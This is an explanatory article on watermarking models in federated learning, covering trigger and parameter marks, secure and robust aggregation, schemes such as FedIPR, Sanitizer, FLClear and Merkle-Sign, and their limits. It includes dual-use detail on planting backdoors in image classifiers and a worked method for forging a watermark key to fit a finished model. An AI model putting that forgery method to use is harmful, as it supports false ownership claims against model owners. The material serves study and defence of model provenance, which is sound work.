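# Watermarks in Federated Learning: What Each Use Proves and to Whom

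## Federated learning, watermarks, and what a mark can prove

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. The data may be typing history on people's phones, or records that hospitals and banks cannot share. Each phone or institution trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm.

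A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately plants in a model or its training data, and that the holder of a secret key can later test for. Model owners first wanted watermarks to show who owns a copy. Federated learning brings together parties who do not fully trust one another, and researchers have found more uses for watermarks there. A participant can plant one to show that it took part, to check that the server counted its contribution, or to check that the server erased its data after it left. A server can plant one to trace a leaked copy or to expose members who collect the model without helping to train it. These uses rely on largely the same techniques, but they differ greatly in what a successful check proves and who has reason to believe it.

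### One round of training

A participant (many papers write "client") trains on its own data, and the server, or aggregator, combines the results. The model they share is the global model. An update is the change to the global model's parameters that one participant sends in one round.

At the start of a round the server sends the current global model to the participants, or to a random fraction of them. Each one trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then takes an average in which participants with more data weigh more. If participant $i$ holds $m_i$ of the $m$ training examples and returns parameters $w^i_{t+1}$, the new global model is

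$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, w^i_{t+1}$$

and the next round begins from there. Averaging neural networks number by number sounds reckless, and it can be. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When both had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either parent. Federated learning gives everyone the same starting point in every round.

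Averaging is also the first obstacle for anyone who wants to leave a mark. Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data, and one parameter is currently 1.00. Ordinary training leads each participant to raise it by 0.02. One of them raises it by a further 0.50 as part of a mark, and so reports a change of 0.52. The server computes (9 × 0.02 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.07, and the parameter moves to 1.07 instead of 1.02. Only 0.05 of the added 0.50 remains. With a hundred participants, 0.005 would remain.

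Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, write the general case for $n$ participants who send gradients $g_i$ (the directions in which the error grows fastest, so that training moves the parameters the opposite way), one of whom adds a marking gradient multiplied by a boost $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Big(\theta_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big) - \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{n}\, g_{\text{mark}}$$

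Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. The bracketed term is the model the server would have computed without the mark, and the last term is the mark at $1/n$ of its strength. A boost of $\alpha = n$ restores the mark to full strength. In the example, though, the participant would then report a change of 5.02 while everyone else reports 0.02, which is easy to notice. The mark also fades as later rounds of ordinary training overwrite it, so a participant that wants a lasting mark generally has to keep planting it.

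### Trigger marks and parameter marks

A trigger mark is a behaviour that the owner trains into the model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gave the standard construction. The owner picks a secret set of inputs, assigns each one a wrong label, and trains the model on these pairs along with the ordinary data. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the same inputs and measures the share that return the planted label, called the trigger success rate. Qin and colleagues stamp a two-by-two-pixel patch on a few training images and relabel them, so that a dog with a small red square in the picture is labelled "bird". The check needs only query access, or black-box access, which means being able to send the model inputs and read its answers.

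This is technically a backdoor, the same thing an attacker plants to make a model misbehave on command. In the definition that Adi and colleagues use, a model $\hat M$ has a backdoor with trigger set $T$ and planted labels $T_L$ if it errs rarely on normal inputs and gives the planted answer almost always on triggers:

$$\Pr_{x \notin T}[\hat M(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \in T}[\hat M(x) \neq T_L(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

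where $f(x)$ is the correct label. Intent appears nowhere in it. Neural networks have more parameters than their task requires, and the spare room that lets an attacker hide a backdoor lets an owner hide a mark. In federated learning this has an awkward consequence, since a server that defends itself well against backdoors will tend to remove its participants' trigger marks too.

A parameter mark is stored in the model's parameters. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret matrix $X$ with one row per bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each entry of row $j` by the matching model parameter and adds the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. For example, with parameters (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), the row (1, −1, 0.5) gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.25 =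 0.75, so the bit is 1. The row (−1, 0.5, 0.2) gives −0.3, so the bit is 0.

Planting runs the same computation inside training. Training normally minimises an error $E_0$ on the task. Uchida and colleagues minimise

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda\, E_R(w)$$

where $E_R$ grows as the sums stray to the wrong side of zero and $\lambda$, which they set to 0.01, keeps the mark from dominating the task. The parameters settle in one of the many arrangements that solve the task about equally well and also spell out the bits. A 256-bit mark in an image classifier left the test error at 7.97 percent, against 8.04 percent without a mark, and a mark stayed complete after they had deleted 65 percent of the parameters.

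*FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets each participant in federated learning plant both kinds of mark by adding two such terms to its local training. Each kind has a practical advantage. A thief who offers a stolen model only through an online service blocks the parameter check, which needs access to the model's parameters (white-box access), but cannot so easily block queries. The parameter mark encodes a long string that can identify a particular party.

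### Hiding updates and filtering them

Two techniques that federated systems use for other reasons decide much of what marks can do.

An update can leak information about the data behind it, so secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the participants' updates. In the protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. *LightSecAgg* (2021) illustrates this masking with three users. Suppose their updates are 4, 7 and 1. The first and second users share the mask 50, the first and third share −20, and the second and third share 33. The server receives 4 + 50 − 20 = 34, 7 − 50 + 33 = −10 and 1 + 20 − 33 = −12. When the server adds these, the masks cancel and leave 12, the sum of the original updates. If someone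 drops out partway through, the masks no longer cancel, so participants exchange shares of their secrets in advance, and those who remain help the server remove the leftover masks.

Qin and colleagues point out that even with secure aggregation, the server can omit updates or tamper with them, and the participants cannot detect this from the model they get back.

Robust aggregation protects the model against bad updates. It replaces the plain average with a rule that limits or discards outliers. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, state the guarantee as follows. Let $X$ be all the updates, of which a fraction $\epsilon$ may be arbitrary, and let $S$ be the uncorrupted ones. The rule $f$ must satisfy

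$$\Big\| f(X) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} s \Big\|_2 \;\le\; \beta \cdot \sqrt{\|\Sigma_S\|_2}$$

The left side is the bias, the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates. On the right, $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the honest updates, and the square root of its norm is their standard deviation in the direction where they differ most. Attackers can therefore shift the result by at most $\beta$ times that standard deviation.

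The strength of the guarantee depends on $\beta$. For weak rules such as the median or the trimmed mean, $\beta$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Lee and colleagues note that $d$ typically exceeds $2^{30}$, about a billion, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ more than about 32,000 and the guarantee nearly useless. For strong rules, $\beta$ does not grow with $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) give it as $O(\sqrt{\epsilon})$ in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, so the permitted bias shrinks as the corrupted fraction does.

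Practical strong rules repeatedly find the direction in which the updates vary most and drop those that lie far out along it. Lee and colleagues propose one such rule, RandEigen, which is fast enough for large models and reduces accuracy by at most 2 percent when nobody attacks. Their proof requires the fraction of corrupted updates, $\epsilon$, to be below one twelfth, but in experiments the rule worked with a fifth of the updates corrupted.

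This kind of filter cannot distinguish harmful outliers from harmless ones. In the example with ten participants, even the simple median returns 0.02, which removes the mark completely whether or not it was boosted. A server can also use the filter deliberately to remove marks.

The two protections also conflict, because robust rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking*, Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues (2023) note that homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, similarly limits the server to linear operations such as sums, which excludes medians and filters.

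### Two meanings of "Byzantine aggregation attack"

Computer scientists call a member of a system Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by lying. In federated learning, the phrase "Byzantine aggregation attack" covers two opposite situations. Some participants may send harmful updates to corrupt the aggregation, which is the case Lee and colleagues study, assuming an honest server. The phrase also covers attacks by the server itself, which cheats during aggregation. Qin and colleagues explain that an outsourced server coordinating rival banks or hospitals has no long-term stake in the model, and could skip updates to save computation or sabotage one institution to favour another.

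The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists defences against malicious servers separately from aggregation rules that tolerate bad participants. The distinction matters for watermarks because robust aggregation does not help a participant who suspects the server, which runs the aggregation itself. Below, a "Byzantine participant" may send arbitrary or harmful updates, and a "dishonest server" omits, alters or filters updates against the participants' interest.

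### From a match to a probability

Verifiers rarely recover a mark without errors, so a check needs a limit on how many to allow. Li and colleagues accept a trigger mark if the share of wrong answers on the triggers stays below a preset limit, and a parameter mark if the number of wrong bits stays below a preset limit. The limit should depend on how often an unmarked model would pass by chance.

For bits the calculation is short. An unmarked model should match each bit of a 64-bit signature with probability one half, as if by tossing a coin. On average 32 bits match. The probability that at least 56 match, meaning at most 8 are wrong, is

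$$\sum_{i=56}^{64} \binom{64}{i}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{64} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 2.8 in ten billion. This is a p-value: the chance of a result at least this good if there were no mark. A laxer threshold of 40 matching bits would let through about 3 percent of unmarked models.

The coin-toss assumption holds only if the claimant fixed the signature and the key beforehand, independently of the model. With the random version of Uchida and colleagues' matrix, it then holds exactly, because each row's entries are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so the sum for any given unmarked model is as likely to be positive as negative. In the simplest ambiguity attack, someone who has already seen the model picks any matrix, reads off the 64 bits it produces, and calls them the signature. All 64 bits match and the formula gives a probability of about 5 in $10^{20}$,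 but the match is worthless as evidence. Trying many keys also weakens the evidence, though less severely. A claimant who tests a billion keys without disclosing it has roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one that passes the 56-bit threshold.

The same calculation works for trigger marks, with different odds. If a model picks among ten labels at random, each equally likely, it has a one in ten chance of giving the planted answer to any one trigger, and it would give 10 or more planted answers on 20 triggers about 7 times in a million. Adi and colleagues assume this kind of random labelling for inputs with no correct answer, but the assumption is shakier here because a real classifier may well put every picture of coloured noise in the same class. If the owner happened to plant that class on all the triggers, an unmarked model would pass. A sensible check therefore also runs the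 triggers on models known to be unmarked.

Even a tiny p-value rejects only the hypothesis being tested. Li and colleagues state theirs as "the model is not plagiarized", but their calculation supports only the narrower conclusion that the match did not arise by luck. Other evidence is needed to establish who planted the mark, when they did so, and whether the present holder has a right to the model. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) test for marks in training text. Their hypothesis is that the model was not fine-tuned on that text, so rejecting it supports a claim about data use, not ownership.

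When a participant audits the server, the evidence of cheating is a missing mark rather than a present one. The participant may wrongly accuse an honest server if averaging dilutes the mark too much to detect. The coin-toss formula doesn't apply to this error, which can only be measured in trials with honest aggregation.

### Five questions to ask of any mark

What a mark can prove depends largely on who plants it, who holds the key, who runs the check, what access the check needs, and who must be honest for the result to mean anything. Adi and colleagues call a scheme privately verifiable if the checker must see the secret key. An outside judge can then run the check only if the owner trusts the judge not to leak the key, because anyone who knows the triggers in it can remove the mark much more easily.

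WAFFLE, which Lansari and colleagues describe as the first watermarking technique for federated learning, is meant to let the server recognise its model if a participant copies and resells it. The server trains the mark into the model before the first round, because participants receive usable copies before training ends. It then refreshes the mark after every aggregation, because the mark would otherwise wear off after several rounds of averaging. The slides *SRDS2021 WAFFLE* (2022) note that the usual method for making trigger marks requires access to the training data, which a federated server lacks. WAFFLE instead uses artificial images of random patterns on a noisy background.

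| Question | WAFFLE |
|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The server, before training and again after each aggregation |
| Who holds the key? | The server, which keeps the trigger images and their labels |
| Who runs the check? | The server |
| What access does the check need? | Queries to the suspect model |
| Who must be honest? | The server throughout; the participants during training, though any of them may later copy the model and try to strip the mark |

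A match gives the server good reason to think that the suspect model was derived from its own. A court would also want proof that the server had chosen its triggers before the dispute began. Participants can't use the mark to prove to anyone that they contributed, because it would look the same whether or not a given participant had ever sent an update.

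## How participants put their own marks into a shared model

Participants who want their own evidence can embed marks while they train. Averaging weakens each mark, and all the marks have to fit into one model without damaging each other.

### Boosting one participant's mark

The earliest schemes dealt only with the way averaging weakens a participant's mark. In 2021 Liu, Shao and colleagues published *Secure Federated Learning Model Verification*, in which a participant plants a trigger mark and scales up the gradient that carries it. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes this scaling as a way to compensate for the small influence that any single participant has on the average.

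Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, developed the idea for systems in which participants encrypt their updates homomorphically. The server never sees a readable model, so it cannot plant a mark the way WAFFLE does. Instead, the participant who initiates the training plants the trigger mark and amplifies its gradient. Encryption makes this boost harder to detect, because a server that only adds up encrypted numbers cannot notice that one update is ten times too large. The scheme assumes that all parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but may try to read each other's data. It gives evidence only to the initiator.

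### FedIPR's three-part loss

FedIPR gives every participant a mark. In each round, participant $k$ receives the global model $W^t$ and minimises

$$L_k = L_{D_k}(W^t) + \alpha_k\, L_{T_k}(W^t) + \beta_k\, L_{B_k,\theta_k}(W^t)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the participant's own data $D_k$, the second is the error on its secret triggers $T_k$, and the third measures how far the parameters are from encoding its secret bits $B_k$. A participant that wants no mark sets $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ to zero.

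Li and colleagues use adversarial examples as triggers. These are ordinary images with small changes, computed on a separate network, that push a classifier towards a wrong label. The participant mixes these images into its training batches.

The key to the parameter mark is $\theta_k = (S_k, E_k)$, where $S_k$ specifies which parameters hold the mark and $E_k$ is a secret matrix that works like the one Uchida and colleagues use. Li and colleagues put the marks in the normalisation layers. An image network has many channels, each responding to some learned feature, and a normalisation layer multiplies each channel's output by one adjustable scale number. These scale numbers, written $W_\gamma$, carry the bits. In the published version, every participant uses the same scale numbers, so the matrices rather than the locations keep the marks separate.

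If $b_j$ is the sum that the participant reads for bit $j$, and the target $t_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the third term of the loss is

$$L_{B_k,\theta_k} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(\mu - t_j b_j,\ 0)$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1 and the target is $+1$. A sum of 0.04 has the right sign but costs 0.06, so training keeps pushing it up. A sum of 0.25 costs nothing, and training leaves it alone. No training example appears anywhere in this term.

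### How many bits fit

Two participants using the same matrix could not plant the strings 010 and 101 respectively, because the two strings require opposite signs for every sum. With different matrices, each bit is a separate condition on the shared scale numbers, and participants can plant only as many bits as one set of numbers can satisfy at once.

In a model with only two scale numbers, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, one participant's bit might require $\gamma_1 > 0$ and another's $\gamma_2 - \gamma_1 > 0$. The values $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 2$ satisfy both. If a third participant's bit requires $-\gamma_2 > 0$, no values satisfy all three.

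In FedIPR's general result, $K$ participants each plant $N$ bits in $M$ channels. If $KN \le M$ and the columns of all the matrices taken together are linearly independent, some setting of the scale numbers carries every bit of every mark. This holds even if each sum must exactly equal its target of $+1$ or $-1$, which is stricter than the marks need. Those conditions give $KN$ independent linear equations in at least as many unknowns, and such a system always has a solution.

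Beyond the limit, when $KN > M$, the paper guarantees a share of correct bits of at least

$$\eta \ge \frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

The argument is that a model with $M$ channels can satisfy $M$ of the conditions for certain, and half of the rest will be satisfied by chance. Li and colleagues give the example of 10 participants who each embed 100 bits in the same 600 channels. Of the 1,000 bits, 600 are certain to be correct and half of the other 400 are correct by chance, for a total of 800, or 80 percent. A participant with 80 of its 100 bits correct still has strong evidence, since random guessing would get at least 80 right only about 6 times in ten billion.

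The guarantee has three weaknesses. First, it is an average over random matrices, so an unlucky choice can do worse. The formula gives 83 percent for the example with two scale numbers, but at most two of the three bits fit there. Second, it counts everyone's bits together, so it would still hold if six participants had perfect marks and the other four had only chance matches. Third, it shows that a suitable setting of the parameters exists, but not that the model would still do its job with that setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge this last gap. Within the limit, their detection rates sometimes fell slightly below 100 percent, which they attribute to the competing demands of the main task.

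Each participant's evidence is strongest when their watermark is $M/K$ bits long, where $M$ is the number of channels and $K$ is the number of participants. For 10 participants and the 896 channels that Li and colleagues use in AlexNet, a small image classifier, that is about 90 bits. A participant who needs only a p-value below 0.0001 can use a watermark of 18 to 550 bits.

Large federations are harder because they can run out of channels. According to the paper, each participant needs more than 40 bits, so 10,000 participants would need over 400,000 channels, and the largest of the three test networks has 2,304. The last three convolutional layers of the same AlexNet hold more than two million weights, which could in principle carry far more bits. But when Li and colleagues trained the finished model further without the marking terms, marks in those weights faded sharply, while marks in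 the normalisation layers stayed at 100 percent.

*Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines capacity differently, as the largest number of keys that a model can hold before its performance drops by a chosen amount. This definition accounts for the loss of accuracy that FedIPR's theorem leaves out but its experiments show. When 20 participants each planted 100 triggers, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. When they each planted 100 bits, it fell from 91.7 to 90.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.5 to 74.3 percent on CIFAR-100. The second drop slightly exceeds the 2 percent that Li and colleagues give as their worst case. A federation willing to lose one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 could plant 50 bits per participant, but not 100.

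### Uneven data and robust aggregation

Participants rarely hold similar data. One hospital may see mostly children and another mostly heart patients. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving ten participants very different mixtures of classes. The table compares the share of correct bits they measured under the most uneven split with the minimum their formula gives.

| Network (channels) | Bits per participant | Total bits | Guaranteed share | Measured share |
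|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (896) | 50 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| AlexNet (896) | 100 | 1,000 | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| AlexNet (896) | 200 | 2,000 | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| AlexNet (896) | 300 | 3,000 | 64.9% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-18 (2,048) | 200 | 2,000 | 100% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18 (2,048) | 300 | 3,000 | 84.1% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-18 (2,048) | 500 | 5,000 | 70.5% | 78.5% |

The marks do better than the formula requires, and the uneven data barely affects them, though it does reduce the model's accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy was around 82 percent under this split, against 89 or 90 percent under a milder one, while trigger success stayed above 99 percent in both.

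Robust aggregation affects the two kinds of mark differently. Ten participants, each with 80 triggers and 80 bits, trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and the server combined their updates in four ways.

| Combining rule | How it works | Trigger success | Correct bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Keeps everything | 98.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the updates that lie closest to their neighbours | 79.8% | 100% |
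| Bulyan | Selects updates in a similar way, then trims each parameter | 68.7% | 98.8% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter | 63.3% | 97.5% |

The weakest trigger result is still far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and Li and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching 63 percent by chance at around $4 \times 10^{-30}$. Trigger marks also weakened when the server used only a random subset of participants in each round, falling to 62.5 percent in the worst case, while parameter marks kept at least 96 percent of their bits.

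One likely reason for the difference is that a parameter mark needs only small changes to a few hundred numbers, repeated until the bits are right. A trigger depends on changes in many layers at once, and trimming can remove some of them. The tests offer only limited reassurance, though, because they did not include a filter like RandEigen, which finds the direction in which updates vary most. They also involved federations in which marking was common, and a lone participant with an unusual update would stand out more.

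### When triggers collide

FedIPR's triggers are individual images, and a network can memorise many of them. With 6,000 triggers, 300 from each of 20 participants, AlexNet still gave the planted answer 98.9 percent of the time. Collisions become a problem when a trigger is a pattern that works on any image, such as a small red square in the corner. If one participant teaches the model that the square means "bird" and another teaches it that a similar square means "ship", the averaged model combines conflicting training. Luo and Chow (2024) point out in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* that the model may then learn neither mark.

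A more serious worry is that if a federation lets its members plant backdoors as marks, it cannot easily object when one member's backdoor makes the model read a stop sign with a certain sticker as "ahead only".

Their remedy, Sanitizer, runs on the server and does not interfere with the participants' training:

1. The server takes each submitted model and trains it to do badly on a small set of clean examples. Ordinary accuracy collapses to guesswork while the backdoor survives. Luo and Chow observe that the units whose weights change most in the process are the ones most closely tied to the backdoor.
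2. The server extracts those units as a small network of their own and searches for the pattern that activates them. It spreads the search over many rounds, so that the trigger gradually takes shape.
3. It prunes the backdoor units before it averages the models.
4. After the last round, it teaches the finished model each trigger again, but only on an artificial background that belongs to one participant, such as a plain colour with the participant's name on it.

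The sticker then has no effect on a real stop sign, and two participants with similar triggers can each demonstrate their mark on their own background. Luo and Chow report near-perfect success in verifying marks. Sanitizer used 85 percent less graphics memory than searching each whole model in every round, and ran at least five times as fast.

Under this scheme, participants lose most of their independence. The server needs to see every individual model, which secure aggregation would prevent, and it learns an approximation of each participant's secret trigger. Because the server plants the final version of each mark, it could also plant one for a company that never took part, or leave out a real participant's mark. Luo and Chow assume a trusted server, and their marks are reliable only if that assumption holds.

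Other designs keep parameter marks from colliding. Zhang, Tang and colleagues presented FedMark in 2024 as a large-capacity scheme. It is the only earlier parameter-based method that *FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) credits with avoiding collisions without limiting the number of participants or relying on an honest server. *FLClear* also credits it with resisting forgery, but notes that it requires the participants to collaborate, which restricts a hospital that wants to protect itself without asking its competitors for help.

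*RobWE* (2024) applies to personalised federated learning, in which participants share most of the network but each keeps its own final layers. Each participant puts its private mark in its final layers and plants only a slice of a common mark in the shared layers. The server hands out these slices and rejects participants that tamper with them. Private marks cannot collide because nobody averages the final layers, but they protect the participant's own version of the model and prove nothing about the shared part.

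### A picture in place of a bit string

FLClear's marks are images that a person can recognise. An image classifier turns a picture into a short list of scores, one for each class. The same weights can also run backwards. Where a layer computes $y = xW^T + b$, its reversed counterpart computes $(x - b)W$, and a chain of such layers turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Each participant chooses a secret list of random numbers, called a vector, and a picture such as a logo. During local training it minimises

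$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, L_c$$

so that the network still classifies correctly when it runs forwards, and produces the logo from the secret vector when it runs backwards. For the second term, $L_c$, the participant makes many noisy copies of its vector. Copies that point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) should produce the logo, and copies further off should not, which makes it harder for someone to find a working vector by trial and error.

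Anyone who checks the mark needs the model's parameters, the vector, and some normalisation statistics that the participant kept from training the reversed network. The checker runs the network backwards and either inspects the resulting image by eye or scores it with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images.

With 10 to 50 participants and moderately uneven data, similarity stayed above 0.9 on most of the four datasets that Gu and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.91 to 0.88 as the number of participants grew. To express capacity in bits, they also used pictures made of black and white or coloured squares. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds up to 3,072 bits, more than three times what all of FedIPR's participants together can safely store in AlexNet's 896 channels, but FLClear has no theorem on how many such pictures fit into one model. Across their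 tests, 0.7 to 2.4 percent of the bits came out wrong.

Gu and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions to the low similarity between random vectors. That similarity depends on the number of classes, because each vector has one entry per class. With ten classes, two random vectors reach a similarity of 0.95 only a few times in a million. With two classes, as in a model that classifies scans as tumour or no tumour, they would reach it about one time in ten, so a federation of ten hospitals would have four or five clashing pairs on average. All four datasets in the experiments had at least ten classes.

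The tests also cover only a narrow range of aggregation methods. All five are variants of averaging that address speed or uneven data. None discards outliers, so the tests do not establish whether the pictures would survive a robust aggregation rule.

| Question | FedIPR | Sanitizer | FLClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | Each participant | Each participant, then the server again on a separate background | Each participant |
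| Who holds the key? | The participant | The participant, and the server once it has recovered the trigger | The participant |
| Who runs the check? | The participant | The participant | Anyone to whom the participant gives the key |
| What access does the check need? | Queries for triggers, parameters for bits | Queries | Parameters |
| Who must be honest? | The server, in combining the updates | The server, throughout | The server while it combines the updates, though it may later tamper with the model |

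### What a mark says about a contribution

If a participant finds its mark in the finished model, and everyone agrees that the participant chose the key before training began, the mark shows that an update carrying it influenced the model. Luo and Chow measure whether the trigger works and describe this as verifying "contributions", but the test gives no information about the participant's data.

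In FedIPR's loss, the term for the parameter mark uses only the scale numbers, the secret matrix and the secret bits. A participant could drop the first two terms, adjust the scale numbers until its bits appeared, and return the global model otherwise unchanged. For 80 bits in AlexNet's 896 channels, reading the mark takes about 72,000 multiplications, compared with about 220 million to run one image through the same network. The participant would do almost no work, and the others' training would still improve the model.

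The method does not rule this out, and the experiments in FedIPR do not test it. The free-riders in those experiments returned old models or added random noise, and did not try to plant a mark. A trigger mark would take somewhat more work, since the participant would have to train on its trigger images, but 80 images are far fewer than the 5,000 that each of ten participants would get from an even split of CIFAR-10. A participant with mislabelled or deliberately harmful data could also plant a perfect mark.

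The strength of a mark is also a poor measure of how much a participant contributed. The penalty for a bit falls to zero once the bit is safely correct, so a participant with 100 examples and one with 10,000 can both end up with 80 correct bits out of 80. Averaging does give more weight to participants with more data, which helps their marks, but the weights depend on the amount of data they report. A missing mark is inconclusive too, because the participant may have chosen not to plant one, the server may rarely have selected that participant, or a robust aggregation rule may have trimmed the mark away. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* notes that some existing marks also weaken as more participants join, which is one reason its scheme splits a single key among a group.

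Measuring a contribution requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The standard tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project. Let $v(S)$ be the performance of a model trained by a group $S$. The value of participant $i$ among $n$ participants is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

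which is the improvement that $i$ brings on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could join.

Suppose participants A, B and C each put a mark into a shared model, but only A and B have useful data, and their data is similar. Training with either A or B alone improves accuracy by 60 points over an untrained model, training with both improves it by 70, and adding C never changes accuracy. A therefore adds 60 points if it joins before B and 10 if it joins after. Averaged over all joining orders, A and B each contribute 35 points and C contributes 0. A watermark check would find all three marks and rank the participants equally.

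Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every possible group of participants, which is about a thousand models for 10 participants and a million for 20, so in practice people approximate. Someone also has to choose the test data, and a participant whose patients are rare in the test set will be undervalued. The calculation usually relies on individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A participant's mark avoids these problems because it is meant to prove much less. *TraCemop* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluating contributions and protecting ownership as two separate gaps in federated learning, and tries to fill both with one framework.

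## How a participant's mark can convince an outsider

Suppose a hospital finds all 80 bits of its mark in a model that a company is selling. The hospital knows that it chose its key before training began, so it needs no further proof. A court has only the hospital's word for that, because anyone with a copy of the model can produce a matching key and string of bits in minutes. Showing the key is also risky, because anyone who sees it can remove the mark or make the same claim themselves.

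### Fitting a key to a finished model

In the simplest ambiguity attack, a forger accepts whatever bits a random matrix produces. A forger can also choose the bits first and then build a key to fit them. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) prove in *FedSOV* that FedIPR's parameter marks are open to this attack, and give an example with the four parameters 0.1048, 0.1316, 0.1148 and −0.1190. To make the first bit 1, the forger needs four numbers whose products with these parameters add up to a positive total, such as 1.

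1. The forger freely picks numbers for the last three parameters, for instance −0.5, −0.5 and −4. Their products add up to −0.0658 − 0.0574 + 0.4760 = 0.3528.
2. The first parameter must supply the missing 0.6472. Dividing by 0.1048 gives about 6.2, which completes the row.
3. The forger repeats this for every other bit, aiming for −1 wherever it wants a 0.

The model does not change, so it works as well as before. An odd-looking value like 6.2 might raise suspicion, but a careful forger can avoid that. The forger draws each row from the same bell curve that an honest owner would use, reads the bit it produces, and reverses all the signs in the row if the bit is wrong. A 64-bit string takes about 32 such reversals. If the string looks random, as an encrypted company name would, the matrix is statistically identical to an honest one.

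The calculation of chance matches assumes that the claimant fixed the key without reference to the model, so it doesn't hold if the claimant chose the key to fit the model. Gu and colleagues designed FLClear's picture marks to resist forgery and to let people check them by eye, but even a recognisable logo doesn't show when someone chose its key.

A forger can also fake a trigger mark by computing adversarial examples on the suspect model and presenting them as the mark's secret inputs. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes a more troubling version. Some adversarial examples are transferable, meaning they also fool independently trained networks, so a malicious accuser can submit them as evidence and win against a model that nobody stole. Liu and Zhang conclude that defending against such claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial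 examples.

*FIT-Print* (2025) deals with model fingerprints, which identify a model by the answers it already gives to chosen inputs, with nothing planted. A developer who registers transferable inputs, which draw the same answers from other models, can falsely claim models that others register later, so an early date does not rule out a false claim. FedIPR's participants compute their triggers as adversarial examples on a separate network, so the same worry applies. If the triggers transfer well, unmarked models will also give the planted answers, and only a test on models known to be unmarked will reveal this.

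### Committing to the key in advance

An early date does help with parameter marks. *Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) fixes the keys in public with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Each participant sends the server its key and a signed hash of that key. The server embeds all the keys in the final model and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The server signs the root together with the time and broadcasts the signed record before publishing the model.

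The root of the hash tree is public from the start, but each participant keeps its key secret until it makes a claim. It then reveals the key, a description of the model, and the hashes that lead from the key to the root, about ten for a tree with a thousand entries. Public checkers recompute the root, test the key on the suspect model, and vote on the result. A forger who fits a key to the model afterwards fails, because that key does not lead to the published root.

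The date makes the coin-toss calculation valid again, provided the claimant did not commit to a huge number of keys. One root can cover a billion keys, but the claimant would then need about 30 hashes to link a key to it, so checkers could limit the number of keys by limiting the number of hashes.

A thief could also broadcast its own root early, steal the model later and train its own key into the copy. Li, Wang and Liew answer that the thief would have to guess the network's structure in advance, because the commitment includes it. Guessing it is not hard if the federation uses a popular design such as ResNet-50. A court would do better to compare both sides' copies, since the thief's copy should carry both marks and the original should carry only one.

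Every claim also reveals a key. An eavesdropper can then retrain a copy of the model until that key no longer works on it, and sell the copy. Li, Wang and Liew call this a spoil attack. Spoiling one mark in ResNet-50 took less than a second. The participant whose key was revealed can ask another participant to prove their mark with a key that is still secret. Both keys lead to the same root, so this proof shows that the first participant was on the list too.

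This works only if the other marks survive the attack. With 200 participants and random patterns as triggers, only 59 percent of the marks survived. When the triggers came from a network that the participants had jointly trained, 99 percent survived.

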